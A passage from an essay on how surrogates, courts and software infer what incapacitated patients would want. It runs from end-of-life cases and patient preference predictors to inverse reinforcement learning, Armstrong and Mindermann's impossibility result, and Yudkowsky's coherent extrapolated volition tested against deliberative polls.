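Three years later, in *In the Matter of Mary Hier* (1984), the Massachusetts Appeals Court had to interpret the behavior of a patient who kept pulling out her feeding tube. Mrs. Hier was ninety-two and had spent fifty-seven years in a New York psychiatric hospital. A pouch in her esophagus and a hernia made eating nearly impossible, so in 1974 surgeons had put a tube through her abdominal wall. In April 1984, after she had pulled it out several times in a week, she let a surgeon examine her, but when he came back with a new tube, she shook her head and clasped her hands over her abdomen.

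The opening then closed, and only major surgery could restore the tube. This operation normally kills fewer than one patient in twenty, but the court put her risk at perhaps one in five or more. Staff would have had to restrain her for about a week afterwards, and she would probably have pulled the tube out again. The trial judge found that if she had capacity, she would refuse the operation.

Justice Armstrong upheld that finding. Because Mrs. Hier lacked capacity, he treated her resistance as evidence of "the burden that she feels" from this kind of medicine, not as a legally effective refusal. She had also said both that she wanted to live and that she wanted to die, which he considered a common kind of wavering.

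Mrs. Hier also resisted her injections of thorazine, an antipsychotic, but the trial judge authorized those. Armstrong saw no inconsistency, reasoning that she seemed to object to the needle and that, because the drug had helped her for years without side effects, she would put up with the injections if she could appreciate their benefit. This reasoning is sensible, and it resembles Phillips and Wendler's example of the patient who feared needles. But their patient regretted his fear, and nothing in Armstrong's opinion suggests that Mrs. Hier regretted hers. Armstrong gave her resistance great weight against the surgery but very little against the drug, and the medical merits of the two treatments seem to explain most of the difference. With so little evidence of what she valued, the court came closer to judging her best interests than its language suggests.

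Armstrong also considered the possibility that the thorazine would calm her enough to accept surgery. He said the trial judge could then reconsider, because her opposition had been a substantial part of the evidence. So a treatment the court had ordered could change the evidence about what she wanted. If the drug cleared her mind, her new attitude would be better evidence than her old one, but if it only made her docile, her new attitude would be worse evidence. Armstrong required a "meaningful" change but didn't explain how to tell the two cases apart.

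### How sure a court must be

A standard of proof sets how sure a court must be before it accepts a claim. Civil cases usually require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard, though lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The *Roe* court used the ordinary civil standard for appointing a guardian. To prevent violence, the state could override Roe's refusal of treatment, but only if it proved beyond a reasonable doubt that serious harm was likely.

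In *In re Conroy* (1985), New Jersey's Supreme Court let the strength of the evidence it required depend on how much the patient was suffering. Claire Conroy was an eighty-four-year-old nursing-home resident with severe, permanent physical and mental impairments. Her nephew wanted doctors to remove her feeding tube, but she died with it in place before the court ruled. The judges set out three tests for patients like her:

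- **Subjective:** there is clear evidence that this patient would have refused the treatment. It can come from a living will, her remarks, her reactions to other people's treatment, her religion or her past medical decisions.
- **Limited-objective:** there is some trustworthy evidence that she would have refused, and the burdens of living with the treatment clearly outweigh the benefits.
- **Pure-objective:** there is no such evidence, but the burdens markedly outweigh the benefits, and her pain is so severe that continuing treatment would be inhumane.

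A vague or casual remark made long ago counts for less than a considered and specific one. The evidence about Conroy, including her habit of avoiding doctors, met none of the tests.

Missouri required clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes before life-sustaining treatment could be withdrawn. Nancy Cruzan had been in a persistent vegetative state since a car crash in 1983, and her parents asked the state hospital to stop feeding her by tube. A former housemate recalled her saying that she would not want to live unless she could be at least halfway normal. Missouri's highest court found this evidence too weak. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the United States Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Constitution allows a state to require this standard of proof. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that a wrong decision to continue treatment may still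 be corrected, but a wrong decision to withdraw it cannot be, because the patient will have died.

Other people who had known Cruzan then came forward with similar memories. A Missouri judge found the evidence clear and convincing, and she died that December after doctors removed the tube. Her case supports Rehnquist's point that new evidence can turn up, but if her friends remembered correctly, the state had kept her alive against her wishes for years.

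Cruzan was unconscious, and courts are often stricter when a patient has some awareness, according to *Best Interests and Decisions to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Johnson and Cerminara, 2025). The paper focuses on the minimally conscious state, in which a patient shows slight, inconsistent signs of awareness and can feel pain. Michael Martin, a Michigan patient in this state, had repeatedly told his wife that he never wanted to live dependent on machines. After watching films about people who could no longer feed or dress themselves, he had begged her not to let him live that way. The Michigan Supreme Court refused to let her stop his tube feeding because he had not clearly said he would refuse it in his present condition.

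Robert Wendland's case in California ended the same way. Days before his accident, he had talked with his wife about her father's slow death and told her, "Don't let that happen to me." The trial judge strongly suspected that Wendland would have wanted to die, but ruled that the evidence was not explicit enough. Wendland had also repeatedly pulled out his feeding tube, but this resistance did not get the tube removed, although Mrs. Hier's had helped her avoid surgery.

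Johnson and Cerminara argue that these courts claimed to apply substituted judgment but demanded something close to an advance directive. Hardly anybody foresees the exact brain injury they will suffer. If courts accept only a precise description, surrogates can never infer what the patient would have wanted, even though such inference is the standard's purpose. Johnson and Cerminara would accept remarks about situations that are similar enough. They also cite Buchanan and Brock's suggestion that courts give more weight to specific and repeated preferences, and consider the number and reliability of the witnesses who report them.

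If the evidence of a patient's wishes falls short, the usual next step is to decide by the patient's best interests, but that doesn't always help the surrogate. In the Wisconsin case of Edna M.F., a woman with dementia had said thirty years earlier that she would rather die of cancer than lose her mind. Her sister asked to withdraw tube feeding. The statute allowed this in her best interests only if she was in a persistent vegetative state or had clearly stated her wishes for these circumstances, so the court refused. Johnson and Cerminara reasonably find it absurd that this makes a conscious patient's interests depend on whether she once said the right words.

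English judges applying the same Act and the same balance-sheet method have reached different results on similar evidence. In *W v M*, a woman's family testified that she had often said she would not want to live in complete dependence. Her carers thought she was in pain or discomfort perhaps 25 to 30 per cent of the time. The judge continued her tube feeding, partly because she had never considered whether it should be withdrawn if she were minimally conscious. A few years later, in *M v N*, another judge heard that a woman with multiple sclerosis had visited her parents, who had dementia, and told her daughter, "if I ever get like that shoot me!" He accepted her family's account of her views and let the feeding stop.

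Johnson and Cerminara are persuasive about Martin, whose remarks were repeated, consistent and close to what happened to him. They are less persuasive about Edna M.F., who had three decades to change her mind. The handful of reported cases they analyze can't establish how often families lose, but the cases do show that a strict standard of proof favors keeping patients alive. If a patient would have refused treatment, continuing it overrides her wishes every day, and she may feel the effects if she is minimally conscious.

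Sometimes there is no evidence of what a patient would have wanted. Lizbeth Young, a seventy-year-old Florida woman, had been estranged from her family for years and had lived in shelters. She got a public guardian only after she had lost capacity. In 2020 she was in hospital with advanced dementia and almost no cognition. Tube feeding and long immobility had left her with infections, bleeding and skin ulcers over much of her body. Nobody knew her well enough to say what she would have wanted. Johnson and Cerminara think the best-interests standard is meant for cases like this, and that withdrawing the tube was in her best interests.

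### How well relatives guess

Most surrogates decide without a court's involvement, so the quality of the decision depends on how well they know the patient. The best-known measurement of their accuracy is *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler that pooled sixteen studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 hypothetical scenarios. In a typical study, researchers might ask a patient whether she would want antibiotics for pneumonia after a severe stroke, while her husband separately predicts her answer. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them as surrogate or had already discussed her wishes with them.

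This is a poor score, since tossing a coin would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. But it measures only how well surrogates predict what patients say today about an imaginary illness, which may differ from what the patients would choose if they became ill. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) point out that people are bad at forecasting how they will adapt. Many who think they would rather die than live with a spinal cord injury find life with one better than they expected. A husband who predicts that his wife would accept treatment, because he correctly foresees that she would adapt, is marked wrong if she ticks "refuse treatment".

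The vignettes also leave out most of what happens when a surrogate makes a real decision. He may talk with doctors for a week and hear from siblings who remember things he doesn't. He may also be exhausted and frightened. Nobody knows whether these conditions make him more or less accurate, because the patient usually can't say afterwards whether he was right. So the 68 per cent figure gives good reason to doubt that relatives simply know what the patient would want, but it doesn't measure how often surrogates are right in real decisions.

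### Predicting from other people's answers

Annette Rid and David Wendler responded to these results by proposing a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want if they lost capacity, then look for correlations between their answers and their age, sex and other characteristics. A hospital could then enter an unconscious patient's characteristics to predict what she would choose.

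Ada's case shows both the appeal and the danger of using such a model. If the model were told only that she was a fifty-four-year-old woman who would die without blood, it would almost certainly predict that she would accept it. If it were also given her religion, it would probably predict a refusal, but it would base that prediction on what other Witnesses say, with no information about why Ada holds her belief.

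*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) reported the first such predictor, as a proof of concept. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train and test three models that predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used the sort of information that hospitals already hold, and a personalized one used more about the individual's preferences. Each was tested on people whose answers had not been used in training. Accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners.

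That result is notable, but it concerns one treatment, and participants were again answering a hypothetical question. Interpreting it also requires knowing how many of them wanted resuscitation. If two-thirds did, a program that always answered yes would score 67 per cent without using any information about individual participants.

Other researchers have tested whether general-purpose language models can predict patients' choices. Cheng and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 samples of patients' choices and had it predict further ones. Its accuracy averaged 70.5 per cent in one experiment and 69.9 per cent in another. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample questions to 64 per cent with ten, then leveled off. Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict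 Patient's Preferences*, ran a similar test on fifty synthetic patients based on real choices about cancer care. Each patient chose forty-eight times between two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost.

A model can do well on such tests by learning what patients generally prefer. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the earlier figure of about 70 per cent came from data in which preferences were very similar. That figure therefore did not show whether language models can predict the choices of people who differ from one another, as a surrogate needs to do.

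On a related problem, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could learn a person's views about which patient should receive a donated kidney. Showing the models twenty of that person's decisions brought little or no systematic improvement. A simple neural network trained on the same twenty decisions reached 82 per cent accuracy, or 76 per cent in a version that allowed for indecision. The decisions therefore contained enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it. However, choosing between strangers is not the same as choosing one's own treatment, and the test only put examples in the prompt, without retraining the models.

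### The personalized predictor

*Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical program, the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4), that would infer a patient's values and use them to predict which treatment she would choose. Developers would build it by training a large language model further (fine-tuning it) on material by or about her. This material could include emails, blog posts, health records, questionnaires, recorded conversations, and her browsing and purchase history.

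The P4 is still mostly a proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. One of them owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype, but this is the developers' own figure and for now deserves less weight than a test on held-out data like the Swiss one. Ahmad (2025) writes in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* that hospitals have not yet deployed AI surrogates in clinical practice.

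Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's answers to a social survey about 85 per cent as often as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, for example, a simulation with that score matches 68 per cent of them (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). Earp and colleagues find the result encouraging and suggest that similar accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the review's figure for relatives isn't adjusted for how consistently people answer, so the two figures are not comparable.

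| Predictor | Evidence it uses | What it predicts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives, in the 2006 review | What they know of the patient | Her answers about imagined illnesses | About 68% |
| Starke and colleagues' models | Survey data from 1,811 people | Whether a person wants resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, in Cheng and colleagues' tests | Samples of a patient's choices | Further treatment choices | 70.5% and 69.9% |
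| Simple neural network, in *Who Gets the Kidney?* | Twenty of a person's choices | Who that person thinks should get a kidney | 82%, or 76% with indecision |
| Simulations from interviews | A two-hour interview | Answers to a social survey | About 85% of the person's own consistency |
| The P4 as proposed | Writings, records and interviews | The treatment that fits the patient's values | No formal test yet |

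### Objections to the P4

The proposal attracted more than a dozen published replies. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) worried that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. It could then give the majority's answer in the patient's favorite phrases, and her family would find it hard to tell. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning affects a model, and that only testing will show whether the problem remains. That is fair, but the kidney results suggest the worry is more than theoretical. Starke and Jox also urged researchers to attempt a proof of principle, and both later worked on the Swiss models.

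Language models can also give opposite answers when someone rephrases the question. Starke and Jox say nobody would trust a brother who favored or opposed life support depending on the wording. Earp and colleagues answer that framing affects humans too, and that developers can test prompts until the answers are stable. Stable answers could still be wrong, and if a patient dies after her doctors withhold treatment, nobody can ask her whether the prediction was right. Earp and colleagues accept this, but say the same is true of a husband's guess. They propose comparing software and relatives on vignettes and, where possible, studying people who are about to lose capacity.

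The software's data pose another problem. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues expect that most people will leave few records that bear directly on medical decisions, and that many of their other records will be misleading. Someone who posts cheerful pictures may be hiding a decline that her children have watched for months. Earp and colleagues would add structured interviews and health records, and would get each person's permission before using the data. They note that people also present a polished version of themselves in advance directives. Interviews would help most with the shortage of data, but they would not stop the software from reproducing mistaken forecasts, such as a healthy person's belief that life in a wheelchair would be unbearable.

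Preferences also change. Ahmad warns that a system may treat outdated values as current, an error he calls the "frozen self", and *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticizes existing approaches for ignoring setting, timing and relationships. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 could include data from the patient's last few weeks, whereas her advance directive may be many years old. This helps if she was still writing and talking in those weeks.

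Some critics think that even a perfect predictor would not respect the patient. Starke and Jox argue that respecting someone's autonomy means understanding her reasons, which only another person can fully do. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma with little chance of recovery is useful, even if nobody knows exactly why. A P4 might also cite evidence, such as an old email in which he said so, for the family to judge. The family could check that the email exists, but not whether the P4 based its prediction on it.

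Marco Annoni objects that satisfying a predicted preference does not respect autonomy, because the patient makes no choice. If it did, he argues, doctors could secretly give a competent patient a placebo whenever they predicted she would approve. Earp and colleagues answer that a competent patient's actual choice comes first, and that inferred values matter only once she can no longer choose. Substituted judgment is usually justified in the same way, so Annoni's objection applies as much to a relative who carefully infers the patient's wishes as to software.

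The hardest objection to answer is that the P4 would take over the decision. Its designers intend it as optional advice for human surrogates. But Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues point out that American courts put substituted judgment ahead of best interests, so doctors may feel bound by what looks like the best available evidence of the patient's wishes. Starke and Jox think that once a predictor is known to be more accurate than relatives, nobody will be able to disregard it. Earp and colleagues agree with a reviewer, who compared the P4 to Pandora's box, that the risk is real. They propose counselling for families, rules that keep people responsible, and small trials that look for pressure to defer. These safeguards could work while the software is about as accurate as a relative, but as it improves, families will find it harder to explain why they ignored it.

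Ahmad also argues that wrongly predicting that someone would refuse resuscitation is worse than the opposite mistake, which doctors and relatives can still review. He proposes penalizing the first error more heavily in training, much as Missouri demanded stronger evidence before ending treatment. He also notes that Black and Hispanic patients in America are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of mistrust and cultural preference. A model trained on these records could reproduce the effects of mistrust as if they were patients' wishes, but forcing it to predict equal rates for every group could erase real differences in what people want.

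### Which choice the software predicts

Most of these tests train or score a model on what people say they would choose. The P4 has a slightly different target. Earp and colleagues, including Wendler, say it should find the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if a morbid fear of needles would have led her to refuse it. This is much like Wendler's endorsed-life approach.

This is a problem for the proposed tests. Suppose a woman wants to live but says in response to a vignette that she would refuse an intravenous drug because needles terrify her. A P4 that works as intended would recommend the drug, and the test would count that as an error. Researchers could ask participants whether they endorse the fear behind their answer, but then they would be measuring something different from what the surrogate studies measured.

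Even with this adjustment, the P4 automates substituted judgment and does not extrapolate, because it is meant to identify values the patient already held. Given Ada's hospital records and thirty years of letters about her faith, a working P4 would predict that she would refuse the transfusion. Its prediction, like her brother's judgment, would not depend on whether another decade of study would have changed her mind.

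## What evidence could show what a wiser person would want?

The P4 would need evidence of values that Ada already holds. Anyone extrapolating her volition would also need evidence of how those values would change if she learned more and thought longer, and her letters contain very little of that. Yudkowsky assumes that a superintelligence would have far better evidence. It might have a complete readout of a person's brain, or at least an approximate model of their mind, and it would also use everything else it knows, such as which of Fred's boxes contains the diamond.

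Yudkowsky wants to define what people would want as a question of fact, so that an AI can estimate the answer as it would any other. The estimate need not be exact, because CEV is meant to find agreement across humankind and many individual details may not matter. In his example, a system assigns a 99 per cent probability that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on some proposal under a perfect extrapolation, even though its forecasts for individuals may be much less reliable.

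That works only if the errors for different people mostly cancel out. If the system overestimates how much argument reduces people's hatred, it will make the same mistake about everybody, and including more people won't correct it. The method also has a moral limit, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of Fred might be a person. Yudkowsky recognized that ruling out such simulations could make the forecasts less accurate. He worried that it could also bias them on particular moral questions, such as which simulations are sentient, and in 2004 he put the problem off.

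### Working back from choices

No such readout exists today, so research on value learning has relied mainly on what people do. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. A program is given a person's choices and searches for the reward function, or scoring of outcomes, that best explains them. The method usually assumes that the person chooses well apart from random slips. That assumption fails for a woman who smokes every day and wishes she could stop. Random slips would not produce the same choice every day, so the program infers that she values smoking.

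Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for two kinds of systematic error, false beliefs and plans that people later abandon. Their program represents the second kind with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. A larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = $55 today, so a person takes $100 now. If the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 100/31 ≈ $3.23 and 110/32 ≈ $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger one, but on the thirtieth day she takes the $100.

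The simulated people in the paper walk around a small map looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut shop near the end and eats there instead. This is odd if she simply wanted the cafe, or if she simply wanted donuts, because an identical donut shop was closer to where she started. A better explanation is that she preferred the cafe but didn't foresee how tempting the donuts would be at close range. Beth has similar tastes but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

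The program infers what people want from routes like these. It models many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience and how randomly they choose. It then calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route, and gives more weight to those more likely to take it. If a noodle shop near Beth's route is closed, the program includes the possibility that she wanted noodles but didn't know this.

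One test involved somebody who eats at the donut shop twice and takes the long way round to the cafe once. A program that ignores temptation infers a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. They showed the same three trips to fifty people, and 27 of them (54 per cent) also thought so, but the reported margin of error, seven points either way, includes an even split. The clearer result came from 120 people who saw two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe, then rated explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and Beth had avoided it.

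These experiments show that the program draws roughly the same conclusions as human onlookers. They can't show that those conclusions are right, because Alice and Beth are invented and nobody can ask them. Evans and colleagues acknowledged this and said later work should prioritize more realistic settings and a better benchmark than human judgment.

Some of that later work models people who are still improving. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model someone who starts out choosing badly and gradually improves. One kind of learner eventually does about as well, on average, as the best fixed strategy. Another settles into choosing well with occasional random slips. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring such a person's preferences, and prove that in other cases no guarantee is possible. A learner is a better stand-in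 for Fred than someone who already chooses well. But her reward function never changes, so she only gets better at pursuing it. If Fred stopped wanting to kill Steve because his values had changed, the model could not represent that.

### What Fred's answer can show

False beliefs are the easiest errors to test for. Suppose a helper starts by thinking there is a 0.9 chance that Fred wants the diamond and a 0.1 chance that he wants box A itself, perhaps because his grandfather made it. If Fred wants the diamond, there is a 0.5 chance that he thinks it is in box A and asks for that box. If he wants the box itself, he is certain to ask for it.

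Fred asks for A. Using Bayes' rule, the helper multiplies the starting probability of each possible desire by the chance that Fred would ask for A if he had that desire, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to 1. The products are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the diamond and 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for the box, so the probability that he wants the box rises from 0.1 to 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18.

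The helper now tells Fred that A is empty, and he asks for A again. Suppose a man who wanted the diamond would do this with a probability of 0.05, and a man who wanted the box would do it with a probability of 0.95. The products become 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225 and 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the probability that Fred wants the box is 0.095/0.1175, or about 0.81. If he had switched to B instead, the same method would have made the helper almost sure that he wanted the diamond.

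| What the helper has seen | Fred wants the diamond | Fred wants box A itself |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| He asks for A | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| He hears that A is empty and asks for A again | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| He hears that A is empty and asks for B | 0.99 | 0.01 |

So a helper who suspects a factual error can tell Fred the truth and see what he does. Ada's surgeons did much the same when they explained the risks of refusing blood before her two operations. She still refused, which is good evidence that she wasn't refusing simply because she was unaware of the danger. Nobody gave her a history of the doctrine, so we don't know how she would have responded to one.

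The test also depends on whether Fred trusts the helper. The figure of 0.05 is right only if a man who wanted the diamond would nearly always believe the helper. If there were a 0.3 chance that such a man would suspect a trick and ask for A anyway, Fred's second request would raise the probability that he wants the box to only about 0.41.

### The same behavior from opposite values

The calculation also relied on an assumption so natural that it is easy to miss, which is that Fred tries to get what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little behavior reveals without it. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents the person's values, together with a planner, which turns those values into behavior and includes all the person's biases. Here are two such descriptions of Fred:

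- Fred values box A at 1 and box B at 0, and he chooses the box he values more.
- Fred values box A at −1 and box B at 0, and he chooses the box he values less.

Two accounts of Fred both predict that he will ask for box A. But a helper should give him box A if the first account is true and box B if the second is. Extrapolation does not settle which box to give, because what Fred would ask for after better reasoning also depends on which account is true. He would still ask for A under the first account, but would ask for B under the second.

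No amount of watching Fred would rule out the second description, perverse as it is. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows exactly what he would do in every situation, including on hearing that A is empty. But for any behavior and any values someone attributes to him, some planner would produce that behavior given those values, in the extreme case by ignoring the values altogether. An AI with no other evidence could therefore serve him very badly. Whichever policy it follows, he might have a reward function for which that policy's shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

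When explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. By this measure, the perverse Fred is about as simple as the ordinary one, since his program needs little more than two extra minus signs. Two other explanations are among the simplest. In one, Fred wants nothing and carries out a fixed set of responses. In the other, he wants to do exactly what he does at every moment, so he never makes a mistake and a wiser Fred would change nothing.

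A believable account of Fred would have to be longer because it must specify his biases in detail. In one experiment cited in the paper, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need to get such differences right.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about minus signs for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that believable accounts are more complicated, and support this with informal arguments, such as the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule for separating people's values from their mistakes. The conjecture seems plausible, but even without it, the proof raises a serious problem for inferring values from behavior. If opposite values fit the behavior equally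 well and are equally simple, we can't use observation or Occam's razor to choose between them.

### What could separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that other people's values can be known. People judge one another's wishes and errors all the time, and their judgments often agree, so they must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. With a few such assumptions built in, a program might learn the rest from data.

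Evans and colleagues' program puts Alice's impatience in her planner, so it treats going into the donut shop as a mistake. Someone else could put the impatience in her reward function and say that Alice values a donut more when she can smell it, and likes being spontaneous. Her route would be the same on either account, but a helper would steer her away from the shop on the first and leave her alone on the second. Similarly, if Ada fears losing her congregation, that fear could distort her choice, or it could express how much she values the people in it.

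Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, also called Alice, whose hand only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, bets with great confidence, and she calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob, take his confidence as a sign that he holds the unbeatable hand, and call to flatter him by letting him win. She wants the money if she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, and she wants Bob if she estimates them from his manner and calls when she is likely to lose.

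The brain readout Yudkowsky describes would help here because it would contain information that her behavior leaves out. But someone would still have to establish which activity in her brain represents her estimate of Bob's cards. Brain activity doesn't come with labels like those on a program's variables, and even those labels may be misleading.

Researchers can also try to infer a person's decision procedure from her choices. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) does this for people deciding which patient should get a kidney. Some people in an earlier study considered only whether a patient had dependents, so a parent of one counted the same as a parent of five. Others counted how many features favored each patient and chose the higher total. The paper's model learns a rule for each feature and then a way of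 combining them, and it predicts choices about as well as earlier models or better. It can't determine whether someone ignores the extra children to save effort or because she thinks they shouldn't matter. In the first case, a more careful version of her would count them.

She could answer that herself. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), participants choose between actions in moral dilemmas or between films, and a program fits a model of their preferences to these choices. The program then generates plain-language statements of what it has inferred about the three most important dimensions, and the participant affirms or removes each one. This method would give a system that extrapolates volitions what it lacks in Fred's case, his agreement with the account of his motives. But people can be wrong about themselves. Fred sincerely believes that he wants to kill Steve to protect others, so he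 would remove a statement that he is motivated by hatred even if it were true.

### Opinions after deliberation

Fred can show within a minute that the helper is wrong about why he wants box A, but checking a system's forecast of what he would think after fifty years of study would take fifty years. Even then, he would have followed only one of the many paths his life could have taken, and nobody can observe the wiser Fred whose answer the system is supposed to forecast.

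The nearest thing to such a meeting is a deliberative poll, in which organizers survey people, give them balanced information, have them discuss it, and survey them again. America in One Room, held in 2019, was a deliberative poll of 526 registered American voters. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports that their average hostility toward the opposing party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, based on questions such as whether its supporters know enough or think clearly.

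The average opinion in a group can change little even when many individual opinions change. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyzes three large deliberative polls and finds that participants changed position relative to one another instead of all shifting in the same direction. Deliberation could bring people together or drive them apart, depending on the issue, the arguments raised and the opinions they started with. This gives some support to the idea that information and discussion change what people want, but less to the hope that they will make everyone's wishes agree.

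The form of the discussion matters too. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people discussed political topics with a language model, and their beliefs shifted in much the same way as in deliberative polls. But the conversations spread people's answers out, raising the standard deviation by 0.11 on questions from America in One Room and 0.10 on questions from another forum, whereas the original polls had reduced it by 0.13. Both gave participants information and arguments, yet a designer who relied on the polls would expect more agreement among better-informed people than one who relied on the conversations.

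Reflection may also create the preference it is supposed to uncover. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people facing an unfamiliar question rarely have a ready-made preference. They form one by thinking about their values, and the paper proposes a language model that guides them through this with questions. This is a sensible way to find out what someone wants an AI to do. But if the preference did not exist beforehand, the choice of questions probably affects the result, and there is no earlier preference to check it against.

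### Predicting the change with language models

If software could predict how people's opinions change after deliberation, that would show that at least short-range forecasts of this kind are possible. Wali and Tayyab tested this by giving five language models profiles of voters from America in One Room, each listing thirteen attributes such as party, age and income. The models answered the survey as those voters before and after reading balanced briefings. None reproduced the change in the voters' hostility.

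| Who answered | Change in hostility toward the opposing party |
|---|---|
| The voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1's imitation voters became more hostile, while the real voters became less hostile. Three other models' imitation voters also became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real ones, and DeepSeek V3's answers hardly changed. Wali and Tayyab then replaced the political briefings with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. The imitation voters of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times as much as real voters did after discussing politics. At least some of the change in these simulations therefore has nothing to do with the arguments.

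The comparison is imperfect because the real voters also talked to one another, and because thirteen attributes leave out most of what makes a person persuadable. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including the newer GPT-6-sol, and did let the simulated people talk. It began with 640 invented Korean citizens. Before any discussion, GPT-6-sol's answers in these roles differed from national surveys by about 31 percentage points on average.

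Jang and colleagues then put the simulated citizens into groups of six for three rounds of debate. Between 35 and 50 per cent changed sides, and their exchanges were respectful and well argued. But when the researchers hid the other members' contributions, so that each citizen saw only its own earlier turns, the groups in five of the six models ended in nearly the same place as they had with full debate. In GPT-6-sol's debates, groups finished close together on six of seven questions, whether they began unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other or evenly split. On most questions, their final positions differed from the Korean public's.

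This last finding complicates any attempt to find coherent volitions by simulation. CEV treats agreement among people who started out divided as a sign that they want the same thing, but the simulated people here agreed largely because the same model generated all their responses.

Better information about individuals did not solve the problem. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built simulated participants from 498 real people's answers to the first survey. The simulation matched neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions later changed.

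Yudkowsky had in mind a far more capable AI with a detailed model of each mind, so this evidence doesn't refute him. It does count against using current language models as a shortcut. Their errors also cannot cancel out across a population, because each model makes much the same mistake about nearly everyone it imitates.

### Which wiser self?

Even a perfect forecaster would have to decide what to forecast, because a person's judgments can depend on the order of the questions and on which arguments she hears. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently when the questions came in a different order. In another study they cite, some participants changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument for the other answer. An ideal reasoner using Bayes' rule would reach the same conclusion whichever argument she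 heard first, because the rule multiplies probabilities and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result.

If Ada studies the history of the blood doctrine first, she might leave her congregation over it and then hear the doctrine's best defenders only as an outsider. If she hears the defenders first, she might read the same history as a record of believers slowly coming to understand a difficult text. In the two cases, she would know the same facts but reach different conclusions about transfusions.

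Yudkowsky would treat such a case as spread and have the system leave her options open. He was similarly tolerant about the procedure itself. Different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard, and he was content with any of them provided that people ended up somewhere nice to live. But deciding what counts as nice also requires a standard, and people who had reached different results might not agree on one.

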